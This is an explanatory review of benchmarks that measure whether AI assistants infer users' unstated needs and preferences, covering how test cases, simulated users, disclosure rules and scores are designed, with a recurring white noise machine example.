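# Evaluating whether AI assistants infer what users need: test cases, errors and scoring

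## What separates a request, a need and a preference

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for one thing when they need another, or leave out facts that a good answer depends on. Researchers therefore test whether an assistant can work out what a person needs over several turns of conversation, a task called need inference. Need inference is older than computers. Reference librarians learn to interview visitors because the question a visitor asks may differ from the information they need. Technical support staff speak of the "XY problem", in which someone asks about X, the fix they have chosen, without mentioning Y, the problem they want to solve.

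### The terms, with an example

An invented user asks an assistant, "Can you recommend a white noise machine?" (The device plays a steady hiss that covers other sounds.) Those words are the **request**, what the user literally asks for. The **need** is the purpose the user wants served, and at least three purposes fit this request. The user may want to sleep through street noise, soothe a baby, or, as a counsellor, keep people in the waiting room from overhearing conversations in the office. In this example the user is the counsellor, but the message doesn't reveal that.

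A **preference** is a condition that makes one solution to the need better than another for this user. The counsellor has three. It is essential that the machine run all day, so one that stops after an hour is no use. The counsellor also has a strong preference for a machine that needs no phone app and a mild preference for a price under 60 dollars. A **preference-matched solution** serves the true need and also fits these conditions. *Hear2Act* (2026), a set of 480 test scenarios, has the same three levels. In one scenario, a user asks for a cheap flight that must also be nonstop (a hard constraint), should preferably be short (a strong preference) and would ideally leave in the daytime (a moderate preference). "Preference" is a slightly odd word for a condition that rules options out, but using one word for all three levels is convenient.

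The British government's guidance for people who run its projects, Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, attaches a useful note to its definition of user needs: a need is "independent of any proposed solution". By that standard the white noise machine is no part of the counsellor's need. A seal under the office door might do the job too, and an assistant that has understood the need can mention it. (Whether it should is less clear. The counsellor did ask for a machine, and may have tried the seal already.)

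Researchers have not agreed on these terms. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) uses "demand" to mean the outcome a user wants and the constraints on it, so the term covers both need and preferences. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, distinguish "explicit intent" from "latent intent", which roughly correspond to request and need. Anyone comparing scores first has to check which of these each test measures.

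### How a correct answer fails

An assistant could reply to the counsellor with five well-reviewed bedside machines, accurate prices and a fair description of each one's sound. This would be a fine answer to the request, but useless to the counsellor if all five machines switch themselves off after an hour and are set from a phone.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives the same task to different simulated users and grades the task separately from the needs each user expresses along the way. Systems that did well on the task did not necessarily meet those needs, even though the users had stated them. *AURA* (2026) is closer to the counsellor's case, with questions such as "where is Lin Wei?" from someone who wants to know whether she is free. On 100 such questions, a system that answered literally covered 22% of what users implicitly wanted to know. An agent with no separate step for inferring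 intent covered 73%, and adding that step raised this to 80%, so most of the gain came from looking past the literal question. On questions that hid a further goal, the added step made results worse by 9 points, which is discouraging because the counsellor has such a goal. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and long superseded, so the percentages are out of date.

An assistant can also miss a need that is stated in the prompt. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a confident but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks, like a car owner asking about a louder stereo because the engine rattles. Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on a set of command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. The original task stays in the prompt, so the assistant only has to resist bad advice. In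 that respect the test is easier than inferring an unstated need, which makes the size of the drops more worrying.

### The range of what people ask for

Shopping advice is a small corner of what people do with assistants. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, read 1,193 public conversations with chatbots and sorted what users asked for into 57 types of request. The types belong to 14 strategies, and the strategies to six broad modes:

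- finding information
- processing it, as in a summary or a comparison
- getting guidance, or having a task carried out
- creating or altering content
- social interaction
- managing the conversation itself ("Explain like I'm 5")

The white noise message would fall under a type named "rate item(s)", next to a request for good restaurants in Mexico City.

Despite its title, Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy classifies what users visibly do rather than their motives. They chose this deliberately, because very different motives can lie behind the same action. Someone who asks a plain factual question may want the fact or may be checking whether the chatbot gets it right, so even a complete list of requests would not show what users need.

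Their examples also show that users differ in how directly they express their needs. One user asks whether it is possible to quit a job and retake the college entrance examination, then admits to regretting an earlier choice of major, asks about medical schools, and rejects the suggested schools as too famous to get into. This user reveals the need gradually, and it may be changing during the conversation. Another user says hello, adds "no need to assist me" and asks just to chat. That user's request and need are the same, so an assistant that kept looking for a hidden purpose would be annoying.

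### The test arrangement

Testers can seldom be sure what a real user needed, so they usually invent the user. Someone writes a case with a **hidden need**, which the assistant under test cannot see. A **simulated user**, which is a language model or a simpler program, is given the hidden need and plays the person. The assistant talks to it and may ask **clarifying questions**, which narrow down the need or the preferences. A **disclosure rule** determines what the simulated user reveals and when. For example, the simulated counsellor might mention the office only if the assistant asks where the machine will stand. After each turn or at the end, a scorer compares what happened with the case as written. The scorer may be a program or a **judge**, meaning a person or language model that grades the dialogue or the answer.

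| | Assistant under test | Simulated user | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you recommend a white noise machine?" | sees it | sees it | sees it |
| Hidden need: nobody should overhear the counselling | does not see it | sees it | sees it |
| Preferences: all day, no app, under 60 dollars | does not see them | sees them | sees them |
| Disclosure rule | does not see it | follows it | has no need of it |
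| The conversation | sees it as it unfolds | sees it as it unfolds | sees all of it, a part, or only the final answer |

The assistant has only the opening message and the user's answers to its questions. If it guesses that the user wants to sleep better and treats a vague reply as a yes, it commits the error of wrong-need confirmation.

Gong and colleagues require the models playing the user, the assistant and the judge to come from different families, since models tend to favour their own output when they judge. They call this a "decoupled three-party design". Yet in their main experiments Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the judge, and was also among the 17 models under test. They repeated the grading with a DeepSeek model as a check. Narasimhan and Karthik R. (2026), in *τ-Rec-Books*, avoid the problem by not using a model as the user or the judge. A rule-based program answers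 for the user, and the scoring compares the recommended book with the entries in a catalogue of 20,000. This works because a reader's requirements can be fields in a database, but a requirement such as "nobody in the waiting room can follow the conversation" is harder to check that way.

### Two neighbouring tasks

Inferring a need is easy to confuse with resolving an ambiguity. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They write $\mathcal{W}(x)$ for the set of all correct answers to a question $x$, and call $x$ ambiguous when $|\mathcal{W}(x)| > 1$. A valid clarification has exactly one correct answer, which must already belong to $\mathcal{W}(x)$. Adding "1967" to the question produces a valid clarification. An assistant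 can also answer correctly without clarifying by giving both names.

The white noise message is different because "white noise machine" means the same thing to the counsellor, the parent and the light sleeper. Rewording the phrase would not tell them apart, and the purposes people might have can't be fully listed. An assistant could try to cover every purpose in one answer, but it would have to think of each one, including the counsellor's. Tang and colleagues describe a similar limit for ambiguity. A model that knows only one of the two films can't ask which one the user means, and even the strongest model they tested knew, on average, clearly fewer valid answers than the questions had.

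Requests, needs and preferences are not sharply separated. Someone who types only "worm" may mean the animal or the malicious program, and has not said what they want to know about either.

Inferring a need also differs from recalling one. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) includes tasks in which the latest message omits something the user or the assistant has already mentioned, sometimes several messages back, and it classifies these as inferring hidden intention. In the terms used above, they mostly test memory. Suppose the counsellor had written earlier, "I don't want another app on my phone." An assistant that then recommends a machine with a compulsory app has failed to recall a stated preference. Searching the transcript usually shows whether the user stated the preference, which the assistant then had to remember, or only gave a clue ("people wait right outside my door")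 from which the assistant had to infer it.

### From question banks to simulated users

Several early datasets of clarifying questions came out of research on web search. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, presented Qulac, a dataset in which two users can both type "dinosaur" and want quite different things. Qulac splits 198 search topics into 762 facets, treats each facet as what one user wants to know, and supplies more than 10,000 pairs of questions and answers from crowd workers. Systems had to choose questions from a fixed bank, because nobody could write answers in advance to every question a system might invent. With an idealised chooser, one good question improved the precision of the top search result by over 170%. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, presented a contest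 called ClariQ, in which systems also had to judge when a question was worth asking. Annotators rated each request from 1 (clear) to 4 (highly ambiguous). *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (2021) gives the examples "What is average charitable donation?", rated 1, and "I'm looking for information on worm", rated 4. In the contest's second stage, real people were to try the best systems and rate whether their questions were natural as well as relevant. The aim was to avoid systems that make users play a guessing game to get a simple fact, such as how many elephants Zurich zoo has. The task in *AmbigQA*, by Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), involves no dialogue. Systems must find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question once for each. Over half of the Google searches sampled for it had more than one answer. Min, Michael and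 colleagues noted that these questions carry clear information needs, unlike bare keywords such as "dinosaur".

A question bank has no reply to a question that nobody foresaw. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static tests, with a transcript fixed in advance, from interactive ones, in which the assistant's question changes what it learns next. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) moved from static to interactive testing by training a language model on Qulac and ClariQ to answer as the user, with the facet as the underlying need. *InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) then built open-ended conversations around hidden context. Each of its 500 opening messages fits two different personas, which makes 1,000 cases, each with its own goal, obstacle and five constraints. The simulated user reveals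 at most one piece of information per message, for up to ten turns, while a judge model applies five yes/no checks to what the assistant has uncovered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 4.39 checks out of 5 in about eight turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 3.63, less than the 4.03 of Falcon3-7B, a far smaller open model. All of these models are now superseded, and their scores may be too high, because the simulated user was told which checks were still open and began to drop hints after two unproductive turns. The checks also measure only how well the assistant gathers information, not the quality of a final recommendation. Later tests require finished work. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the assistant starts from an underspecified request, has to find out what is missing and then uses software tools to complete the task, with three requests per dialogue. The best of nine models completed 69.6% of the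 single requests, and no model got all three right in more than 39.8% of dialogues.

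## Writing test cases whose hidden need is known

A test of need inference requires someone to know what the user needed. Suppose the person who wrote the white noise case just decides that the user is a counsellor. A developer whose assistant guessed "light sleeper" can fairly object that the message fits both and that the choice was arbitrary. Researchers have three main ways to produce a label that avoids this objection. They delete part of a real query that included every relevant detail, look at what a real user went on to say, or write out the user's whole situation before writing the request.

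### Deleting part of a complete query

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built a benchmark called VagueBench by deleting details from complete queries. They began with more than 100,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. Rules on length and unsafe content removed 48.7% of these. Language models then removed greetings, test strings, messages that made no sense without earlier ones, and queries with too little detail to delete. The remaining 4,930 "seeds", about 5% of the original queries, each state everything an assistant needs to answer.

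Zhang and colleagues then split each seed into units. An intent unit is a task the user wants done, and a detail unit is a condition on how to do it, stored as a pair such as (format, five bullet points). To find the units, they look for four kinds of linguistic cue in requests such as "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The average seed has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details.

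| Cue | What it tells the assistant | In the example | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | the kind of task | "summarize" | intent |
| Speech act | that the user wants something done | "Help me" | intent |
| Output type | the form of the answer | "five bullet points" | detail |
| Scope | what the answer should cover | "focusing on the economic implications" | detail |

Deleting cues from the seed produces two shorter versions. The intent-vague version loses only the intent cues, which leaves "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The fully-vague version also loses the detail cues and some other details, which leaves a phrase such as "Help me work on this article". On average, the intent-vague version still expresses 77.0% of the units and the fully-vague version 18.7%. The hidden units are those missing from the shortened query, and they are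 known without guessing because the user wrote them in the seed. A simulated user has the complete query and reveals a unit when the assistant asks about it.

Language models do the labelling, so two graduate students checked it. The students picked out the units themselves in 50 complete queries. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.87, and their agreement with the model's labels was 0.83 and 0.81. This agreement is good evidence that the units are real. The students also judged whether 100 vague queries deserved a clarifying question, and said yes for at least 96% of the intent-vague ones and all of the fully-vague ones. This second check is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the students saw the complete query beside the vague one and knew exactly what was missing. Someone who saw only "five bullet points, focusing on the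 economic implications" would probably guess, correctly, that the user wanted a summary.

### VagueBench's measures and results

Because the hidden units are countable, most of the scoring is arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues use three measures.

- **Ask rate** is the share of dialogues in which the assistant's first reply is a question. A reply that answers the query and then adds "any other preferences?" counts as an answer.
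- **Information acquisition rate** is the number of hidden units recovered per turn spent asking, counted only where the assistant chose to ask. If $\mathcal{T}_{\text{acq}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{acq}}$ are the sets of intents and details it obtained, and $T$ is the number of asking turns, the rate is $(|\mathcal{T}_{\text{acq}}| + |\mathcal{D}_{\text{acq}}|)/\max(T, 1)$.
- **Coverage F1** compares the final answer with all the units in the complete query. It equals $2PR/(P+R)$, where recall $R$ falls when the answer omits a unit and precision $P$ falls when it adds an assumption the user never made.

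For example, an answer that covers three of five units and makes one unsupported assumption has a recall of 3/5, a precision of 3/4 and an F1 of about 0.67. Precision also falls when an assistant hedges by answering several possible needs at once. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents RegretBench, which likewise scores both success and the number of turns it took.

The test set has 250 seeds, each in its complete form and both vague forms.

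| Model | Ask rate, intent-vague | Ask rate, fully-vague | Units per asking turn, fully-vague | Coverage F1, intent-vague | Coverage F1, fully-vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
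| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Without special prompting or training, all seven models nearly always answered straight away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these figures are not current. The units-per-turn column should be read with caution because Gemini's 0.80 comes from only nine of 250 dialogues (3.6%).

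Answering at once was a smaller mistake on the intent-vague queries than the ask rates suggest. Qwen3.5-27B's coverage was 0.58 on complete queries, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully-vague ones. Hiding the intent lowered coverage by only 0.09, presumably because the model could often infer it from the remaining details. Coverage also partly reflects how the model writes answers, since it was far below 1 even when the user had stated everything.

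Prompting Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions made it ask more, but not at better moments. It asked on 42.8% of the complete queries, where there was nothing to find out, and on only 38.4% of the intent-vague ones. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by training the model, rewarding questions that brought out hidden units and led to better final answers. The trained model asked on only 5.2% of complete queries. But its training data came from the same deletion procedure as the test, and on AmbigQA's ambiguous Google searches, its ask rate rose from 1.1% to only 16.3%.

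Zhang and colleagues also analyzed 5,000 real queries to the commercial assistant. Over half lacked critical information, and models asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases. The researchers do not explain how they decided what information was critical, so "over half" should be treated as approximate.

VagueBench's labels are hard to dispute but shallow. "Summarize this article" is a task, and the data includes the user's reason for wanting a summary only if the user happened to mention it. If the counsellor had typed a complete query, it might have been "recommend a white noise machine that runs all day, needs no app and costs under 60 dollars". Deleting words from that query could hide all three preferences, but not the counsellor's need, because the query never included it.

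### Whether the deleted part matters

Deletion can also produce a prompt unlike anything people type, which is one problem that a count of units doesn't reveal. VagueBench's seeds come from the small minority of users who spelled everything out, and when those users write less, they may leave out different things from those a labelling scheme removes. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, started from real omissions instead. For two weeks they logged three junior researchers' conversations with a deep research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a long report. They then compared the first and last versions of each rephrased question. In 176 pairs the last version added something: a limit on scope such as a period or place (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). Some added more than one.

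Missing technical terms are a useful category, because a user who doesn't know a word can't leave it out on purpose. Wen and colleagues imitate this by replacing the term with an everyday one, so "NSAIDs" becomes "pain relievers". To check whether their artificial queries looked natural, they asked GPT-4o to tell them from the researchers' own first attempts. It was right 58% and 54% of the time in two runs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Three people are too few to support a theory of what users omit, but the method would work with more. When Wen and colleagues gave the shortened queries to three agents, the reports met the original need less well, but their citations were no less accurate.

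A deleted part may also turn out to be unnecessary, or its removal may create a different but perfectly sensible task. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the age range, this becomes a request for all users, and an assistant that lists them all has done nothing wrong. Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on each shortened task several times and sort it by the outcomes:

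- If some runs succeed and all end in the same state, the agents can infer the missing part, and the deletion is benign.
- If some runs succeed but the end states differ, the deletion is divergent.
- If every run fails, the missing part is critical to the outcome.
- If every run fails in the same way, the deletion may have created a new task. A judge model checks this, and the authors discard such cases.

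Thirteen office tasks yielded 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. About one candidate in seven, the benign ones and the new tasks, had either nothing worth asking about or a different right answer. The sorting depends on which agents do the runs, so a deletion that causes today's agents to fail may be benign for next year's.

For the test to be fair, whoever writes the case must also make sure that the assistant has some way to find what is hidden. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and, for each, blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints, while always scoring against the full original. When the goal was blurred or missing, the agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the full version. When a constraint was blurred or missing, they completed almost as many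 tasks, but the share of runs that obeyed the original rules fell by 73.0 points. That drop can't be blamed entirely on the agents, because some of those rules were no longer stated anywhere, and an agent that asked about them got no reply. A careful agent might guess that it should leave a file of credentials alone, but it can't guess every rule.

XYEval adds bad advice to the user's request instead of deleting words from it. For most of its benchmarks, a model given the correct solution writes the advice. Wu and colleagues have it phrased as a suggestion ("I think the issue is in...") because an outright instruction would change what the user was asking for, and the original solution might then no longer be correct.

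### Reading the need from the user's next message

The second way to get a label is to let the user supply it. When an answer disappoints people, they often say why. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these explanations to build a benchmark called ExpectBench, drawn from 4.8 million real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat collection. They kept conversations of 3 to 15 turns and dropped coding and mathematics, where correctness matters more than taste. A language model then read the follow-up messages and extracted what the user had hoped for. The benchmark contains 12,000 opening queries and 34,876 expectations, about three per query.

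In the main example, a man gives the assistant his résumé and a job advertisement and asks for a cover letter. In later messages he asks for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone, more personality, perhaps a joke, and a mention that he has just returned to America from China. From these the model extracts five expectations, such as a personable tone with subtle humour. A new assistant writes a letter from the opening query alone, and GPT-4o scores it from 1 to 5 on each expectation. On a sample of 283 expectations, GPT-4o's scores correlated almost perfectly with those of four people (r = 0.963), although kappa, which requires exact agreement, was lower at 0.626.

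The six models tested, all old by now, did poorly. GPT-4o itself did best with an average of 2.72, and the others, open models that were small even when new, ranged from 2.00 to 2.69. In a separate experiment, the models had to predict the expectations from the opening query. Even with ten guesses, the best model covered only about 40% of them.

The low scores have another possible cause, which would apply to newer models too. The expectations come from users who were unhappy with a reply by ChatGPT, so they cover only what one of these systems had already failed to provide and leave out anything it got right the first time. A test built from past failures will make similar systems look bad. It can still rank them, but a score of 2.72 out of 5 doesn't mean that GPT-4o meets about half of what users want.

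There is a deeper difficulty with the timing. Li and colleagues assume that the man had these wishes in mind from the beginning. For the three paragraphs this is plausible. The joke is another matter: he asked for more personality, found the next draft "a bit too excited", and only then suggested a joke. He may have formed that preference while reading the drafts, in which case no assistant could have inferred it from his first message. (Zhang and colleagues note a similar limit in VagueBench, where the hidden preferences are fixed although real ones may emerge or change during a conversation.)

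Many follow-ups don't concern the original need. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort user messages in WildChat. New requests made up 40.40% of all messages, and further attempts at the same request, with feedback, made up 26.51%. Without opening messages, the shares are about 55% and 36%. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) classifies 36.4% of messages after the first as new requests, 30.5% as follow-ups with feedback and 33.1% as follow-ups without it. The definitions differ, which probably explains some of the gap. By either count, a researcher can learn what was wrong with the previous answer from only about a third of later messages.

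ExpectBench's extraction prompt deals with this by excluding new or extended requests. That is sensible for preferences, but it may discard the best evidence about needs. Suppose the counsellor rejects five bedside machines and writes, "How do I stop people in my waiting room from hearing my clients?" This message finally states the need, but Jin and colleagues' scheme would count it as a new request because that category includes substantial reformulations. ExpectBench is therefore better evidence about preferences than about needs.

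A case writer who uses follow-ups should at least record whether each one clarifies the user's intent or rejects or revises it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) makes this distinction and finds that models often treat something the user has withdrawn as still in force. Only a clarification is good evidence of what the user needed at the start. An assistant shouldn't lose marks for failing to foresee a revision, which shows what the user needs now.

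### Writing the user before the request

An author who invents the user can decide what the need was and when it arose. HoosierHelp, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HoosierHelp*, does this for people in Indiana looking for social services such as food, housing or help with bills. The services are real and come from the state's public directory. The users are invented. Each has a hidden profile

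$$p = (n, c, f, R^\star),$$

where $n$ is the need, $c$ the constraints (location, times, documents the person has and so on), $f$ the second choices they would accept, and $R^\star$ the correct service or services. The simulated user knows everything except $R^\star$. The authors choose the constraints so that exactly one service in the database satisfies them for each need. The assistant asks questions, searches the database and finally names a service, and a program checks whether it is the right one.

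Half of the 240 test users have two needs, each with its own correct service. In one transcript, a user asks for help with public safety and with food, and gives separate times for each. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B finds the police department and ends the conversation without searching for food. Across the benchmark, though, a second need made less difference than expected. Qwen3.7-Max got everything right for 68.3% of users with one need and 66.7% of those with two. If its success on each need were independent, we would expect about 47% for users with two, so its failures probably depended more on the conversation as a whole than on the number of needs. GPT-OSS-120B was an exception and fell from 59.2% to 31.7%.

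Second choices were a greater problem. Half of the users first state constraints that no service meets. They have an alternative in mind but reveal it only if the assistant asks whether something could change. One user wants help with taxes near home on a Friday afternoon but would go to the town of Rising Sun instead. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never asks. It drops the Friday requirement, searches the surrounding county and recommends the wrong office. All seven models did worse with such users. GPT-5.4 had the smallest drop, from 72.5% to 55.8%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 85.0% to 38.3%.

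HoosierHelp also checks whether the assistant's searches contained all of the user's constraints. GPT-5.4 scored highest on this check, at only 38.75%, but named the right services for 64.17% of users. Assistants often reached the correct service after an incomplete search, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that the assistant understood the user.

The method's weak point is that it accepts only one correct answer for each case. To make the database searchable, the authors cut it from 9,987 services to 3,971, removing statewide services and those with unclear opening hours or document rules. They acknowledge that several real services may suit the same person, so an assistant can lose a point for a referral that a social worker would have accepted. The opening message also usually names the kind of help the user wants, so the assistant has to discover the user's constraints more than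 the need. Pu and colleagues describe a similar design in UserBench, whose users start with a vague goal and gradually reveal their preferences. The cases that come closest to a gap between request and need are impossible requests, such as "Can you just pay my utility bill for me today?", where the assistant has to find a service that helps with bills instead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded with 50.0% of users who made these requests, against 81.3% of those who asked plainly.

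### A checklist for a valid case

Whichever way an author obtains the label, a case should meet four conditions before it counts as a test of need inference:

1. Several needs fit the opening request.
2. No single need is so likely that assuming it would be reasonable.
3. At least one question would get different answers from users with different needs.
4. The right solution differs between those needs.

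The white noise case, with its sleeper, parent and counsellor, easily meets the first condition.

It fails the second as it stands. Most people who ask for a white noise machine probably want to sleep, so an assistant that assumes this will usually be right. The author could rewrite the request, but it is simpler to write three cases with the same opening message, one for each purpose, and count them equally. InfoQuest does something similar with two personas for each message. With three cases, an assistant that always assumes sleep passes at most one. But counsellors will be far more common in the test than in life, so the test will exaggerate how often a clarifying question is worth the user's time.

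To check the third condition, the author can write down how each of the three users would answer some likely questions. All three may give the same answer to "How big is the room?", but "Where will the machine stand?" distinguishes them because one would say a bedroom, another a nursery and the third an office.

This case is weakest on the fourth condition. A plain 40-dollar machine with a dial and no timer would run all day without an app and suit all three users, so an assistant could recommend it without asking anything and receive full marks. A few trial runs of the kind Pu and colleagues use would expose the problem, since the assistant would keep succeeding without the missing information. One repair is to have the assistant choose from a fixed list in which the best machine for a sleeper shuts off after an hour. Another is to grade the placement advice as well as the product, since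 the sleeper should put the machine by the bed and the counsellor should put it outside the office door, near the people who might overhear.

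## Setting the rules of the simulated user

Even when a case is valid, the score depends on the rules given to the simulated user. Suppose two testers run the white noise case on the same assistant. One instructs the simulated counsellor to mention the office in reply to any question, while the other allows this only if the assistant asks where the machine will stand. If the assistant asks about the size of the room in both tests and then makes a recommendation, it may pass the first and fail the second.

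The disclosure rule therefore has to specify which questions bring out a fact, how directly the simulated user answers, and how it responds to wrong guesses. If the assistant wrongly guesses, "Is this to help you sleep?", the model playing the counsellor may simply agree unless its instructions cover this case.

### One request, three disclosure rules

Narasimhan and Karthik R. designed τ-Rec-Books to measure the effect of disclosure while everything else stays the same. They generated 150 requests for a book and gave each one to three simulated users who want exactly the same thing. The "volunteer" user states every requirement in the opening message. The "mixed" user states one and gives the others if the assistant asks. The "hidden" user also keeps at least one requirement secret throughout. In one request, which 27 books in the catalogue satisfy, the requirements are divided like this:

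| Requirement | Volunteer | Mixed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | stated | stated | stated |
| For young adults | stated | on request | secret |
| Published by 2001 | stated | on request | on request |

The rule-based user recognises which catalogue field (genre, language, country or year) the assistant is asking about, and replies as follows:

- If the field has a requirement that the user may reveal, the user states it.
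- If the field has a secret requirement, the user would "rather not say".
- If the field has no requirement, the user has no preference.
- If the assistant asks "Anything else?", the user gives one more requirement, or replies that there is nothing more to share.
- If the assistant proposes a book, the user accepts or rejects it, never with a reason.

The table below gives the share of runs in which the assistant recommended a suitable book, leaving out requests that no book satisfies.

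| Assistant | Volunteer | Mixed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.975 | 0.756 | 0.283 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, searching by field | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.358 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, searching by field | 1.000 | 0.419 | 0.156 |
| Scripted program that rules out possibilities | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.956 |

The models nearly always found a suitable book when they knew all the requirements, so they could clearly search. GPT-6.1 Sol did badly with mixed users because it often didn't ask questions. In 40–49% of those runs, depending on the search tool, it obtained none of the facts that a question would have brought out. It succeeded in all 101 runs where it obtained all of them. Narasimhan and Karthik R. then told the models that the user might have unstated requirements and that they should ask about them first. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success with mixed users by 59 points, and every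 model reached at least 0.931. The mixed score therefore mostly measures whether a model asks at all. It is a poor measure of how well the model asks, because one broad question that names every field is enough.

Hidden users are harder to interpret. In the science fiction example, DeepSeek's model got the date limit, but the user declined to say more about the genre. After 93 searches, the model proposed *I, Robot*, which the user rejected. It then recommended *Fahrenheit 451*, which isn't in the young adult genre, without proposing it first. In 78% of the failed runs with hidden users, the model recommended a book it had never proposed.

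On a subset of the requests, an instruction to propose books first brought the models to between 0.483 and 0.617. That is roughly the 0.600 of a simple program that proposes popular books until the user accepts one. Narasimhan and Karthik R. next explained the user's rules to the models: a refusal to answer means that a requirement exists, and a rejected book fails at least one requirement. Success rose to between 0.708 and 0.825. So part of the original failure came from not knowing how this particular user behaves, and a tester should report what the assistant knew about the rules along with the score. (Real people who turn down a book usually give some hint of why. The two researchers call the hidden condition a stress test, which seems right.)

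They also made sure that no revealed fact gives away a secret one. For example, a user whose country, the United Kingdom, is secret never asks for British English. The white noise case needs the same care, because a counsellor who mentions "my clients" nearly states the need.

### Users who answer badly

Apart from the refusals, the replies in τ-Rec-Books are clear and relevant. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers users who give unclear or irrelevant replies. It has 1,020 ambiguous queries, most of them written by language models, each paired with a clarifying question. A model wrote how six types of user would respond to each question, which produced 6,120 short dialogues. At each turn, the assistant under test must either answer the query or ask another question. In the paper's main example, a user wants a plan for a three-day trip, and the assistant has asked about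 the destination, dates, budget and activities.

| Type of user | Reply | Expected next step |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, 12–14 March, about 800 dollars, temples | answer |
| Partial or vague | "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." | ask |
| Off-focus | "Is Japan safe to travel right now?" | ask |
| Contradictory | wants it cheap, then says to ignore the budget | ask |
| Factually wrong | wants to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower | ask |
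| Refusal | "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." | answer |

The ten models, all now superseded, had strong tendencies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the expected step after 94.8% of vague replies, but after only 36.8% of precise replies and 35.6% of refusals, because it kept asking questions. Qwen-2.5-7B answered almost regardless of the reply, which was right for 96.6% of precise replies and wrong for most vague ones. An average over user types therefore depends heavily on the mix, and Qwen would score well if more of the users gave precise replies.

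Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as a dialogue goes on, but their figures for the first reply don't fit this well. Eight of the ten models were more accurate on average with the four types that call for another question than with the two that call for an answer, so most of them asked questions too often at that stage. By the next turn, several of the smaller models were answering too soon.

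The expected step is also a design choice. It depends largely on the user type, and nobody marked which details each query needs. An assistant that asks the precise traveller where the flight leaves from therefore loses the point, even though the question is sensible. When a user says "Anything is fine", the assistant no longer has to ask further questions. That is reasonable for a trip, but for a request with serious consequences a tester might want the assistant to ask one more.

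ClarifyMT-Bench can't measure need inference by itself, because its users have no hidden need. It is also static, with replies written beforehand. Its user types are useful for describing how a simulated user talks, and can be combined with a script that holds the facts. A vague counsellor can say "it's for a room at work", and an off-focus one can ask about delivery times first. The factually wrong type can make a case useless, because no assistant can find the need if the simulated counsellor sincerely says that the machine is for a bedroom.

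### What the user says to a wrong guess

An assistant may offer a guess instead of asking an open question, and the user's reaction determines how much a guess is worth. Suppose the three purposes of the white noise machine (sleep, a baby, the counselling office) are equally likely and the assistant knows all three. If a wrong guess gets the reply "No, it's for my counselling office", one guess always settles the matter, and guessing is as good as the best question. If the reply is a bare "No", the assistant needs one guess a third of the time and two otherwise, since two noes leave only one purpose. The average is

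$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2=\tfrac{5}{3}\approx 1.7.$$

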